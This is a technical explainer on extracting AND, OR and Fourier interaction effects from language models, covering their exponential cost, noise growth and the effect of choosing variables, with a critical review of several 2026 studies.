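# Extracting interaction concepts from large language models: what it costs and what approximation can recover

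## What an interaction concept is and why there are exponentially many

An interaction concept is a group of words in a prompt, or of other parts of an input, that together change a neural network's output by an amount that smaller groups of the same words or parts do not account for. The idea belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to explain in understandable terms why a network gives a particular output. Its mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, in which economists and mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s worked out how to divide credit for a coalition's winnings among its members. In a language model, the players are words and the winnings are a score for the model's answer.

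The best-known methods with this ancestry, such as SHAP, give each word one number, so they miss effects that come from words in combination. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) illustrates this with the film-review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words singly give "never" and "fails" positive sentiment each, but don't show that the praise comes from the pair. An interaction assigns a number to the pair itself. There are far more groups of words than single words, so there are far more numbers to compute.

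### Masked inputs and the effect of a set of words

The analyst first divides the prompt into input variables, units that the analysis keeps or removes whole. They may be words, sentences or, for a model that accepts images, image patches. N is the set of all variables and n is their number. A masked input keeps the variables in some set T and replaces the rest with a neutral baseline. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) replace a masked word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, with a fixed vector meant to carry no information. Kang and colleagues replace the word with a placeholder token.

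The analyst computes a single number, the value function v(T), from the model's output on each masked input. Lou and colleagues use the log-odds of one target token (the word or word fragment the model predicts next), v = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives that token. A value of 0 means a probability of 50%, 1 means about 73%, and −2 about 12%. For longer answers, Kang and colleagues instead score how probable the original output is under the model when part of the input is removed. Running the model on one masked input is one model call, the main unit for measuring computation in this line of work.

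The interaction effect of a set S is then

I(S) = Σ over L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(L)

where L runs over all subsets of S, including the empty set and S itself, and |S| is the number of variables in S. The alternating signs subtract whatever the smaller subsets already explain. For a single word the formula gives the output with only that word kept, minus the output with everything masked. Game theorists call I(S) the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi, and in combinatorics it is a Möbius coefficient.

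Take "never fails" with invented figures. A user asks a model whether the review is positive, v is the log-odds of the answer "positive", and only "never" and "fails" count as variables, while the other four words stay in place. Suppose that v(none) = 0, v(never) = −1, v(fails) = −2 and v(both) = 1. Each word alone makes the review look worse, and together they make it look better. The effects are:

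- I(none) = 0
- I(never) = −1 − 0 = −1
- I(fails) = −2 − 0 = −2
- I(never, fails) = 1 − (−1) − (−2) + 0 = 4

They add up to the output on the full sentence: 0 − 1 − 2 + 4 = 1. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, list a recursive property that makes the 4 easier to interpret. Without "never", adding "fails" changes the score by −2. With "never" present, adding "fails" changes it by +2, from −1 to 1. The pair's effect is the difference between those two changes, 2 − (−2) = 4.

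An effect of this kind is an AND interaction, which contributes to the output only when every variable in the set is present. Masking any one of them removes the contribution. The number of variables in the set is the interaction's order, so "never fails" is an interaction of order two. In one prompt, Lou and colleagues found that the interaction between "strong" and "spatial" added 0.87 to the score of the next token "variation".

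### Why an exact match says nothing about the model

The sum that worked for the full sentence works for every masked version of it. For any set T of kept variables,

v(T) = Σ over S ⊆ T of I(S)

and no error remains. The proof takes two lines. Put the definition of I(S) into the right-hand side and count how often each output v(L) appears, with its sign. For L smaller than T the plus and minus signs balance and the term vanishes; for L = T exactly one copy survives. (Some papers first subtract the all-masked output v(none), which shifts every output by the same constant and makes the empty set's effect zero.)

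The 2^n outputs give 2^n equations in the 2^n unknown effects, and this system always has exactly one solution, whether or not the outputs come from a neural network. If n = 10 and the 1,024 outputs are random numbers, the formula still returns 1,024 effects that reproduce them perfectly. An exact match over all masked inputs therefore follows from algebra, regardless of how good the model is.

Researchers often call this identity universal matching and cite it to support the claim that interactions are faithful to the model. But the effects are evidence about the model only if most of them can be discarded and the rest still predict the outputs. This would fail if the outputs were random numbers. Whether it works for language models is an empirical question, and everything that follows depends on the answer.

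### OR interactions

Some words are substitutes for each other. Li and Zhang's example is "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", in which either adjective is enough to make the review negative. Suppose the score is 0 with both masked and −2 in each of the other three cases. The AND description needs three effects for this simple pattern: −2 for "boring", −2 for "disappointing", and +2 for the pair, to cancel the double counting. An OR interaction, which contributes when at least one variable in its set is present, needs one effect of −2. Its formula, for any non-empty S, is

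I_or(S) = −Σ over L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(N∖L)

where N∖L is everything except L. This is the AND formula with the roles of kept and masked exchanged and the sign reversed, as *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (2024) spells out. OR effects on their own also reproduce every output exactly.

In practice, studies from this school split the output into two parts, v = v_and + v_or, and describe one part by AND effects and the other by OR effects. Any split matches the outputs exactly. Because there are about twice as many effects as outputs, the outputs alone cannot determine the description, so the analyst picks the split that minimizes the sum of the absolute effects. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) still uses the definition unchanged.

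### The Fourier description

A further exact description of the same outputs uses parity, that is, whether the number of kept words from a set is odd or even. The Fourier coefficient of a set R is

F(R) = (1/2^n) Σ over T ⊆ N of (−1)^(|T∩R|) v(T)

F(R) is half the difference between the average output over all masked inputs that keep an even number of R's variables and the average over those that keep an odd number, with the odd average subtracted from the even one. For "never fails" this gives F(none) = −0.5, F(never) = −0.5, F(fails) = 0 and F(both) = 1. F(fails) is 0 because "fails" lowers the score by 2 when "never" is masked and raises it by 2 when "never" is kept, and these effects average to zero.

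| Set | Output v when exactly this set is kept | AND effect | OR effect | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| never | −1 | −1 | 3 | −0.5 |
| fails | −2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 4 | −4 | 1 |

All three columns on the right carry the same information as the outputs. The pair is the largest entry in each column, but "fails" has a negative effect, a positive effect or none, depending on the description. A statement such as "the model treats 'fails' as negative" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the description.

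*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for converting between descriptions without further model calls. For AND effects, I(S) = (−2)^|S| times the sum of F(R) over all R that contain S. In the example, I(never, fails) = 4 × 1 = 4 and I(fails) = −2 × (0 + 1) = −2, the same values as before.

The second description, in Fourier coefficients, is useful because it is less sensitive to noise. An AND effect of order ten adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so if each is off by 0.01, the effect can be off by more than 10. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) warns that small noise in the output can significantly change the extracted AND and OR interactions, especially those of high order. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so the same errors can move it by at most 0.01. For this reason, Kang and colleagues search among Fourier coefficients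 and then convert the results to AND effects. The conversion partly reintroduces the problem because it includes a factor of (−2)^|S|, so an error of 0.01 in one coefficient of order five becomes an error of 0.32 in the AND effect.

### The Shapley interaction index

I(S) measures a joint effect with every variable outside S masked. The Shapley interaction index, which Li and Zhang's note credits to the game theorists Grabisch and Roubens, averages the joint effect over all contexts, meaning all sets of other variables that might be present. Each context size gets the same total weight. The index of a set T equals I(T), plus half of every AND effect that involves T and one other variable, plus a third of every AND effect that involves T and two others, and so on. With only two variables, "never fails" has an index of 4. If "impress" were a third variable and the three words had a joint effect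 of 3, the pair's index would be 4 + 1.5 = 5.5. Applied to a single word, the same rule gives the Shapley value, the quantity behind SHAP. With just the two words, "never" has a value of −1 + 4/2 = 1 and "fails" has a value of −2 + 4/2 = 0. These values add up to the right total, but a reader couldn't recover the 4 from them.

### Why some researchers call these sets concepts

An interaction, as defined so far, is a number computed from a model's outputs. The word "concept" comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) give the example "he is a green hand", in which "green" and "hand" jointly push a network towards the meaning "beginner". They call such a combination an interaction concept. They keep only salient interactions, those whose effect exceeds 5% of the strongest effect on that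 input in magnitude, and treat the rest as noise. *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled* (2023) applied the same interpretation to a large language model.

Li and Zhang justify the word "concept" by how the salient sets behave. They reason that if a network had learned concepts, a few of them should be enough to explain its output on an input, the same ones should appear on other inputs of the same category and in other networks trained for the same task, and each should push consistently towards one answer. They tested image, tabular and 3D-shape classifiers and report that trained networks mostly met these conditions. They acknowledge that I(S) may be "just a mathematical transformation" that guarantees the correct sum, and say they cannot prove otherwise in theory.

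Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, from the same group, call the definition of a network's concepts an open problem, set aside its cognitive side, and prefer the term "primitive inference patterns". Kang, Butler and their co-authors, most of them at Berkeley, compute closely related quantities and call them only interactions. Avoiding the word "concept" seems right as a default. The formula would assign an effect to "her" and "to" just as readily as to a recognisable phrase like "never fails", so calling the result a concept claims more than the formula measures.

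The definition also differs from what most interpretability researchers mean by a concept. They search a model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, for an internal feature that stands for something. Early studies matched single filters of image networks to visual concepts, and sparse autoencoders and concept probes are used in a similar way on language models. Such a feature applies to any input, whereas an interaction concept is a set of particular words in one particular prompt. Interaction concepts are identified from inputs and outputs alone, so the method could be used on models that outsiders can reach only through an interface, but it doesn't show how the model computes the effect. Butler and colleagues describe finding influential input combinations as a precursor to answering that question.

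### How many there are

Every variable is either in a set or out of it, so n variables have 2^n subsets, and each added word doubles the count.

| Variables n | All subsets | Pairs | Sets of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 45 | 120 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | about 1.1 × 10^301 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

Listing every effect requires one model call per subset of the input words. At a million calls a second, this would take about one second for twenty words and some 40 million billion years for a hundred. Measuring the effect of a known pair takes only four calls, so the difficulty is not knowing which sets to test. Judging by the last column, limiting the search to small sets helps less than one might hope. Kang and colleagues estimate that earlier interaction methods can handle about 20 inputs.

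Lou and colleagues, writing in June 2026, stayed well inside that limit. They selected ten words per prompt, ran the model 1,024 times for each prompt, and left out larger models and closed frontier models (the most capable systems, usually available only through their developers' interfaces) because they would take too much computation. Practical prompts have hundreds or thousands of words. At that length, any extraction has to approximate, finding the large effects from a tiny fraction of the masked inputs, and it can succeed only if there are few large effects. The question is whether such an approximation can make interaction concepts informative about frontier models in a way that a table of random numbers would not be.

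## Computing every interaction among ten words

Ten words have 1,024 subsets, few enough for an analyst to run the model on every masked input and calculate every effect. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which extends an earlier note by Li and Zhang. Lou and colleagues give pseudocode for it in their June 2026 study. If only AND effects mattered, one formula would be enough. Most of the procedure deals with dividing each output between AND and OR effects and keeping small irregularities in the outputs from dominating the result.

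### From model outputs to a list of effects

The analyst picks ten words and masks every possible subset of them, leaving the rest of the prompt in place. The model processes all 1,024 resulting inputs, and the analyst records the output v(L) for each set L of kept words. Chen and colleagues work through a smaller case by hand, the six-token sentence "A stitch in time saves nine", which has 64 versions, from fully masked to intact.

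The next step divides each output into an AND part and an OR part:

u_and(L) = 0.5 v(L) + γ(L)

u_or(L) = 0.5 v(L) − γ(L)

The number γ(L) is free, and there is one for each masked input. Whatever its value, the two parts add up to v(L). The AND formula applied to u_and gives 1,024 AND effects, and the OR formula applied to u_or gives 1,024 OR effects. An optimiser then adjusts all the γ values together to make the total size of the effects as small as possible:

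minimise Σ over S ⊆ N of ( |I_and(S)| + |I_or(S)| )

This kind of penalty, known in statistics as the lasso, tends to push many effects to zero instead of shrinking all of them a little. Chen and colleagues justify it by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation is usually the most faithful one. The loop stops when the sum changes by less than a set tolerance. The pseudocode places the model calls inside this loop, but the outputs don't depend on γ, so the model needs to process each masked input only once.

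The procedure also allows for noise. Before the division, the optimiser may shift each output by a small amount ε(L), so that v(L) − ε(L) replaces v(L) in both formulas. Lou and colleagues limit the shift to 1% of the difference between the output on the full prompt and the output with all ten words masked. If the log-odds are −3 with all ten words masked and 2 on the full prompt, each output may move by up to 0.05 in either direction. Chen and colleagues allow 2%. With these shifts, the effects reproduce the original outputs only to within the permitted margin. The shifts could also remove some real effects along with the noise.

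Finally, the analyst keeps the effects whose absolute value exceeds a threshold τ. Lou and colleagues leave τ as a setting of the algorithm. Chen and colleagues set it at 5% of the largest effect, while Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, set it at 3% of the average output range across inputs. These rules can give very different thresholds. In the "never fails" example, the largest AND effect is 4 and the output range is 1, so the thresholds would be 0.2 and, if that range were typical, 0.03. Counts of salient interactions from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

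### When two explanations tie

The two-word example is small enough to solve by hand. Its outputs were 0 with both words masked, −1 with only "never" kept, −2 with only "fails" kept and 1 with both kept. For a single word, AND and OR mean the same thing, so each word needs only one column.

| Division of the outputs | "never" | "fails" | AND effect of the pair | OR effect of the pair | Sum of absolute effects |
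|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND effects only | −1 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| OR effects only | 3 | 2 | 0 | −4 | 9 |
| Mixture A | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 5 |
| Mixture B | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 5 |

All four rows reproduce the outputs. In mixture A, for example, keeping only "fails" triggers its own effect of −1 and the OR effect of −1, which gives −2. Mixtures A and B, and every blend of the two, have a sum of 5, the smallest of any division. But in mixture A, "fails" on its own lowers the score and "never" on its own does nothing, while in mixture B, "never" on its own raises the score and "fails" on its own does nothing. We can't determine which mixture is right from the outputs or by choosing the smallest sum.

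Chen and colleagues found the same problem on real models. They tested a smaller and a larger version of BERT, an early Google language model. For each, they ran the optimisation twice on the same sentence with different random starting values for γ, then compared the 100 strongest effects of each type. In the smaller model, 11% of the AND effects and 16% of the OR effects appeared in both runs; in the larger one, 18% and 21% did. The experiments used eight to ten variables per input. With ten variables, two random draws of 100 subsets would share about 10%, so the lowest figure, 11%, is hardly better than chance.

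They attribute the disagreement to the optimiser getting stuck in different local minima. This doesn't seem quite right. The sum of absolute effects is a convex function of γ, so every local minimum is also a global minimum, though several values of γ may reach it. Ties like those in the table, or an optimiser that stopped before reaching the minimum, are more likely causes.

They address this by extracting interactions from two models at once. For each set of words, the revised objective mostly penalises the stronger of the two models' effects, so an effect that appears in both models is penalised little more than an effect in one. On one sentence with ten selected tokens, the two BERT models shared 25 of their 50 strongest interactions, compared with 16 under the original objective. Part of that gain comes from the method rather than the models, because the objective favours agreement.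 Lou and colleagues' pseudocode uses the single-model sum. When they report that one model has an interaction that another lacks, the optimiser could in principle have broken a tie differently for each.

### Measured runtimes

At ten words the procedure takes little computation. Lou and colleagues ran the 1,024 masked prompts in two batches of 512 on one Nvidia A800, a data-centre graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. Their models had up to about 14 billion parameters. They then optimised γ and ε on ordinary processors, which usually took 30 to 60 seconds per prompt. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, the fine-tuning study of May 2026, used the same algorithm on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and reported an average of 30 to 50 seconds per input.

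Chen and colleagues' timings suggest that model size makes little difference at this scale. Joint extraction took 45 seconds per sentence for the two BERT models and 47 seconds for LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, although LLaMA is many times larger than either BERT. Two small image classifiers took 27 seconds. If model calls dominated the runtime, the gap between the language-model pairs should have been much wider.

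Lou and colleagues used 16 models, which form 120 possible pairs, and 20 prompts from each of two datasets. For each pair and prompt, they chose a target token that both models rated highly, so effects extracted for one pair generally can't be reused for another. Testing every pair on every prompt would have required 9,600 extractions, or 80 to 160 hours of optimisation if run one after another. They tested only a selection of pairs, citing the computation required.

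Chen and colleagues went beyond ten words in one check on BERT, treating every token of 15-token sentences as a variable. This takes 32,768 model calls per sentence, 32 times as many as for ten words.

### Three costs that grow together

Exact extraction requires model calls, arithmetic to turn the outputs into effects, and optimisation. The work for each of these at least doubles with every added word.

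The arithmetic is the easiest part to reduce. Applying the definition to each set of words separately takes 3^n terms for n words, because a set of k words sums over 2^k subsets. That is 59,049 terms for ten words and about 3.5 billion for twenty. A standard shortcut, the fast Möbius transform, goes through the words one at a time. For each word, it pairs up the masked inputs that differ only in that word and subtracts the output without the word from the output with it. For "never fails", the outputs in the order none, never, fails, both are 0, −1, −2, 1. The step for "never" turns them into 0, −1, −2, 3, and the step for "fails" turns those into 0, −1, −2, 4, which are the AND effects. For n words, the transform takes n·2^(n−1) subtractions, or 5,120 for ten words.

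The optimiser adjusts two parameters, γ and ε, for each masked input. The table is based on an assumed speed of 1,000 masked inputs a second.

| Words n | Model calls | Time for the calls | Additions per transform | Parameters to optimise | Memory for the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second | 5,120 | 2,048 | 8 KB |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 17 minutes | 10.5 million | 2.1 million | 8 MB |
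| 30 | 1.07 billion | 12 days | 16 billion | 2.1 billion | 8.6 GB |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 35 years | 22 trillion | 2.2 trillion | 8.8 TB |

At ten words, the measured runtimes show that the optimisation takes longer than the model calls. At thirty words, the model calls probably take longer. Each optimiser step then needs an AND transform and an OR transform, plus about as much work again to find the direction in which to adjust the parameters, for a total of roughly 64 billion additions. A computer that does ten billion additions a second would finish a thousand steps in under two hours, while the model calls would take 12 days. At forty words, the calls would take 35 years, and the optimiser would have 2.2 trillion parameters to adjust.

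Hardware that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more words in the same time. At a million calls a second, forty words take 13 days and fifty take 36 years.

### Why noise grows with the size of the set

Even with unlimited speed, the effects of large sets would be hard to trust. Suppose each output carries an independent random error with standard deviation σ. I(S) is a signed sum of 2^|S| outputs, and the variances of independent errors add up whatever the signs, so

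variance of the error in I(S) = 2^|S| · σ²

standard deviation of the error in I(S) = σ · 2^(|S|/2)

Chen et al. and Ren et al. both prove this result. The error is 2σ for a pair of words, 32σ for ten words and 1,024σ for twenty. If σ is 0.01, these errors are 0.02, 0.32 and about 10. An error of 0.02 would barely change the interaction of 0.87 between "strong" and "spatial", but an error of 10 would obscure it.

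Noise is already a problem with ten words. If σ is 1% of the output range, the size of Lou and colleagues' noise allowance, and the threshold is 3% of that range, the typical error reaches 4% for sets of four words, which is above the threshold. Of the 1,024 sets, 848 contain four words or more, so even if the outputs were only noise, more than half of the AND effects would count as salient. This is why the procedure needs the ε terms. It may also help explain why Chen and colleagues' two runs disagreed. They drew the starting values of γ at random with a standard deviation of 1, so the ten-word effect had a typical error of 32 before optimisation, and any of this error that the optimiser didn't remove would differ between runs.

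Some of the noise is rounding error. Many language models run in a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. A raw token score in that range is typically off by about 0.04. If errors of this size are independent and carry into the log-odds, they would reach roughly 1.2 for a ten-word effect and 37 for a twenty-word effect. Higher precision reduces the rounding error. But Lou and colleagues use "noise" more broadly, for any small fluctuation in the outputs that a few interactions can't capture. A prompt with half its words masked is an unusual input, and the model's outputs may vary slightly from one such prompt to the next in ways that higher precision would not remove.

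Averaging repeated calls reduces random error, but only by a factor of the square root of the number of repeats. Bringing the error of a twenty-word effect from 1,024σ down to σ takes about a million repeats of each of the million masked inputs. That is 2^40 calls, which would take 35 years at 1,000 calls a second, compared with 17 minutes for one call per input. Averaging also works only if the error changes from one repeat to the next. A model's probabilities for a fixed input are nearly the same every time, so averaging would not remove the model's idiosyncrasies.

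A machine a thousand times faster would thus allow ten more words, but adding them would multiply the error in the largest set's effect by another factor of 32. Longer prompts need a method that makes far fewer model calls and doesn't depend on long alternating sums.

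## Choosing which words count as variables

Four studies of language models from 2026 deal with long prompts by keeping the number of variables, n, small. An analyst can pick about ten words as variables and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, or merge words into larger units and mask each unit as a whole. The extraction procedure stays the same, but the effects it produces differ from those defined on all the words. In both cases, a short calculation gives the exact difference.

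### Ways to make n smaller

Selecting words is the simplest option. Lou and colleagues exclude words with little meaning of their own, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, then pick ten of the remaining words at random as variables. All other words stay in every masked prompt, so even a long prompt needs only 1,024 model calls. Selection also keeps the masked prompts readable. A 60-word prompt with ten variables has five blanks on average, rather than the 30 it would have if every word were a variable, so the model is still processing text somewhat like its usual input.

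The drawback is that the analyst decides which words can matter before measuring their effects. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) takes its variables from the words that remain after removing punctuation and stop words, the very common words listed in the Python library NLTK. That list includes "no" and "not". In "The film is not good", the word "not" would therefore be part of the background and could never appear in an interaction.

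All four studies mask the tokens of a word together, because different models split words into tokens differently. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* gives the example of "Elements", which is two tokens in Llama-2-7B and one in Qwen3-8B. If tokens were the variables, analysts could not match the effects from the two models. Analysts can also merge words into phrases. In one prompt in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, "New York", "all people" and "KF94 masks" each count as one variable.

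Variables can also be larger units, such as sentences or paragraphs. If each clause of a contract is a variable, a contract with ten clauses has ten variables, however long the clauses are. This covers the whole input, and removing a clause usually leaves the text grammatical. It suits questions about which clauses led the model to its answer, but it can't show which words within a clause mattered.

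With images, the analyst has little choice but to merge pixels into larger variables. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, and a single one rarely matters. Square patches of 16 by 16 pixels reduce the number of variables to 196, still far too many for exact extraction. A grid of three by four gives 12 variables and requires 4,096 model calls. With patches that large, the position of the grid lines affects which interactions appear. If a line runs through a dog's face, the two halves may interact strongly, and that interaction may disappear when the grid moves and the face fits into one patch. Patches are also harder to mask than words. The prompt-sensitivity study notes that filling them with a uniform colour adds artificial information, and blurring them leaves coarse shapes visible.

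### What a fixed background does to an effect

Let A be the selected words and B the background. When the analyst keeps a set T of selected words, the model receives T and all of B. The measured effect of a set S of selected words is therefore

J(S) = Σ over L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(L ∪ B)

where v, and the effects I that belong to it, refer to the full prompt with every word as a variable. Each output v(L ∪ B) is the sum of the effects of all sets inside L ∪ B. Any such set has a part P made of selected words and a part R made of background words. After substitution, I(P ∪ R) appears once for every L that contains P and lies within S, with alternating signs. The signs cancel unless P = S, in which case one copy remains. So

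J(S) = Σ over R ⊆ B of I(S ∪ R)

In the "never fails" example, "never" has an effect of −1 with "fails" masked, and the pair has an effect of 4. With "fails" in the background, the effect of "never" is −1 + 4 = 3. This matches the outputs, where adding "never" when "fails" is already there raises the score from −2 to 1. Whether "never" counts as negative or positive therefore depends on whether the analyst, before running the model, chose to treat "fails" as a variable or as background.

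If two words can replace each other and only one is chosen as a variable, its measured effect may be zero. In the "boring and disappointing" review, "boring" had an AND effect of −2 and the pair +2. If "disappointing" stays in the background, it is never masked, and the measured effect of "boring" is −2 + 2 = 0. The extraction then can't show that "boring" would have been enough by itself.

In a 30-word prompt with ten selected words, each measured effect J(S) is the sum of 2^20, or about a million, effects of the full prompt. J(S) describes what the words in S do together in this sentence, which is often more useful to know than what they would do in an otherwise blank prompt. The 0.87 that Lou and colleagues measured for "strong" and "spatial" is a number of this kind, so it isn't the effect of those two words alone, and it doesn't show that the model combines only two words.

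Interaction orders are therefore unreliable. The fine-tuning study gives an example in which "laws", "of" and "motion" together add 0.41 to the score of the next token "acceleration". If the analyst had left out prepositions, "of" would have been part of the background and the 0.41 would have been counted in the effect of the pair "laws" and "motion". This happens very often when words are selected at random. The table gives the chance that ten randomly selected content words include every word of a given interaction.

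| Content words in the prompt | Interaction of two words | Three words | Five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 24% | 11% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 3.7% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 0.009% | 0.00001% |

When only some of the words in an interaction are selected as variables, its effect is added to the effect of those words. With 20 content words, a three-word interaction has an 11% chance of appearing whole, a 39% chance of being added to the effect of a pair, and a 39% chance of being added to the effect of a single word. In the remaining 11% of cases, none of its words are selected and the interaction is part of the background.

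Effects that involve only background words go into J of the empty set, which is the output with all the selected words masked. This output can already be close to the full-prompt score. Suppose the log-odds are 4 on the full prompt and 3.8 with the ten selected words masked. The effects involving those ten words then add up to only 0.2. A threshold set at 5% of the largest effect would still produce a list of salient interactions, but a reader couldn't tell from the list that the other words had mostly determined the answer.

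### What merging does to an effect

Now suppose that groups of words cover the whole input and the analyst masks each group as a unit. For a set K of groups, the measured effect is again an alternating sum, this time over the subsets of K. An interaction contributes to an output only if all the groups that contain any of its words are present. The same cancellation as before leaves

J(K) = Σ of I(S) over all sets S that have at least one word in every group of K and no words in any other group

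If "never fails" is a single unit, its effect is −1 − 2 + 4 = 1. The total is right, but the analyst can no longer see the reversal within the phrase. Suppose "impress" is a second unit that has no joint effect with "never" or "fails" alone, and all three words together have a joint effect of 3, as in the earlier example. The extraction then reports an interaction of order two with an effect of 3, although it takes three words to produce it.

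The measured interaction between two groups of a and b words is the sum of (2^a − 1)(2^b − 1) effects, or about 1.07 billion for two 15-word sentences. Some of these effects may cancel, so an analyst who saves work by testing whole sentences first, and splits only those with large effects into words, could miss important words. For example, the analyst would discard a sentence whose only effects are +4 and −4, because its total is zero.

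Merging the words of each sentence into one variable makes interactions more accurate to compute, because an interaction between three sentences takes only eight outputs, however long the sentences are. If the outputs have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the error in the interaction has a standard deviation of about 2.8σ.

A merged effect is easy to mistake for the effect of one large set of words, and Wang and colleagues seem to do this in a training method derived from their findings. They want to penalise complex interactions, which they define as those involving at least a third of the words. Calculating all of them during training would take too long, so they divide the words at random into a few groups and penalise the effects of those groups and their unions. Each group must contain at least a third of the words, which they argue makes every sampled effect complex. With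 13 words, a group needs at least five, so there is room for only two groups.

Wang and colleagues put the amount of computation at 2^m for m groups, which implies that the calculation masks whole groups. If so, the effect of a six-word group is the sum of all 63 interactions inside it, 56 of which involve four words or fewer. The penalty would therefore also fall on interactions they call simple. It still seems to help. Models trained with it did better in most settings, both on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer, and in ratings by GPT-5. Their complex interactions also became sparser. But if the penalty covers simple interactions too, the better scores are weaker evidence that complex ones were the problem.

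### The studies of 2026

| Study | Models | Variables | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (May) | 5 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters | words sampled from the prompt, number not stated | 20 in the sparsity check, not stated for the main results |
| Agreement between models (June) | 16 models of under 15 billion | 10 random content words | 20 prompts from each of two datasets |
| Distillation (July) | GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA models of 0.1 to 13 billion | 13 content words from the instruction | test set of a collection of instructions |
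| Prompt sensitivity (August) | 50 models of up to 72 billion | words of the question and the answer options | multiple-choice questions, each in five templates |

**Agreement between models.** Lou and colleagues used the beginnings of sentences from financial texts and Wikipedia articles as prompts. They count an interaction as shared if two models both have it with the same sign. Depending on the model, they found 2 to 22 shared interactions per prediction and 58 to 78 that were not shared. The shared ones were stronger and tended to involve fewer words. To measure how much of the score they explain, Lou and colleagues add up the shared effects and the non-shared effects separately and calculate

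κ = |sum of shared effects| / (|sum of shared effects| + |sum of non-shared effects|)

averaged over the prompts. Among the more advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B, κ was between 61% and 77%. It was lower for older or weaker models such as BERT-large and Falcon-7B. They suggest that advanced models may be converging on a common set of patterns.

κ values of 61% to 77% can overstate how much two models' interactions overlap, because κ adds up the effects before taking absolute values, so effects that cancel hardly count. Suppose the shared effects add up to 3, while the non-shared ones are +3.5 and −2.5. κ is then 3/(3 + 1) = 75%, although the absolute values of the non-shared effects add up to 6, twice as much as the shared effects. Lou and colleagues regard the cancellation as a sign that the non-shared effects are mostly noise, which is plausible. But the background formula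 also raises a doubt about the shared effects. The comparison would count two models as agreeing if one reached a measured effect of 3 by adding −1 and 4, as with "never", and the other had an effect of 3 that didn't involve the background at all.

The study from May tracked interactions in models during fine-tuning on Reddit comments labelled with emotions, legal questions, or general instructions. Within about the first 1,000 training steps, the models lost many interactions, most of them high-order effects that largely cancelled each other. After that, new interactions of the same kind appeared while the gap between training and test error widened. A small set of mostly low-order interactions lasted throughout. In most cases, more than half of this set's strength also appeared in a second model trained on the same data. The study concludes that fine-tuning mainly removes noise and that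 developers could use interactions to decide when to stop training.

Some of the early losses could come from the extraction method. If the extractions were as unstable here as in Chen and colleagues' repeated runs, comparing the model before training with any later version would show large losses at once, even if the model had barely changed. Instability wouldn't explain why most of the new interactions appeared late, so the late gains seem more secure than the early losses.

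In knowledge distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. Wang and colleagues compared six distillation methods. They used 13 variables, which required 8,192 model calls per input, and scored the model's probability for the whole reference answer rather than for a single token. After distillation, most of the students' effects were close to zero and a few were clearly larger. Ordinary fine-tuning didn't concentrate the effects as much.

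They also compared the strongest tenth of each student's interactions with the strongest tenth of its teacher's. For LLaMA-7B, the overlap was 21% before distillation and 22% to 32% afterwards, depending on the method. Two random selections would overlap by 10%. Across three students, the overlap rose in 17 of the 18 listed combinations of student and method. Even with the best method, most of the strongest interactions still differed from the teacher's.

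The change was greatest among complex interactions, those of five or more of the 13 words. These make up 87% of all possible sets, so they would dominate any overall measure of sparsity, but Wang and colleagues still found a larger change in them when measuring simple and complex interactions separately. Across distillation methods, the student's performance correlated more strongly with its overlap with the teacher in complex interactions (0.81) than in simple ones (0.34).

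The study from August comes closest to testing how the background affects interactions. Its variables are the words of a multiple-choice question and its answer options, and its background is the template around them, such as "Answers:" and "A.". The five templates differ only in details such as capital letters, colons and the marks after the option letters. For the question "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs", changing the template barely affected the interaction between "lay" and "eggs", which went from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

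When the new template changed the model's answer, about half of the salient interactions switched sign, and only 3% to 7% kept both their sign and roughly their size. Most were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. To compare models, the study divides the change in each salient effect by the average of its absolute values under the two templates. The resulting score is 0 for an effect that doesn't change and 2 for one that vanishes or switches sign. Each model's average score fell between 1.27, for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the most stable of the 50 models, and 1.75, for Mistral-7B-v0.3. If every effect kept its sign, a score of 1.27 would correspond to a change in size by a factor of about 4.5.

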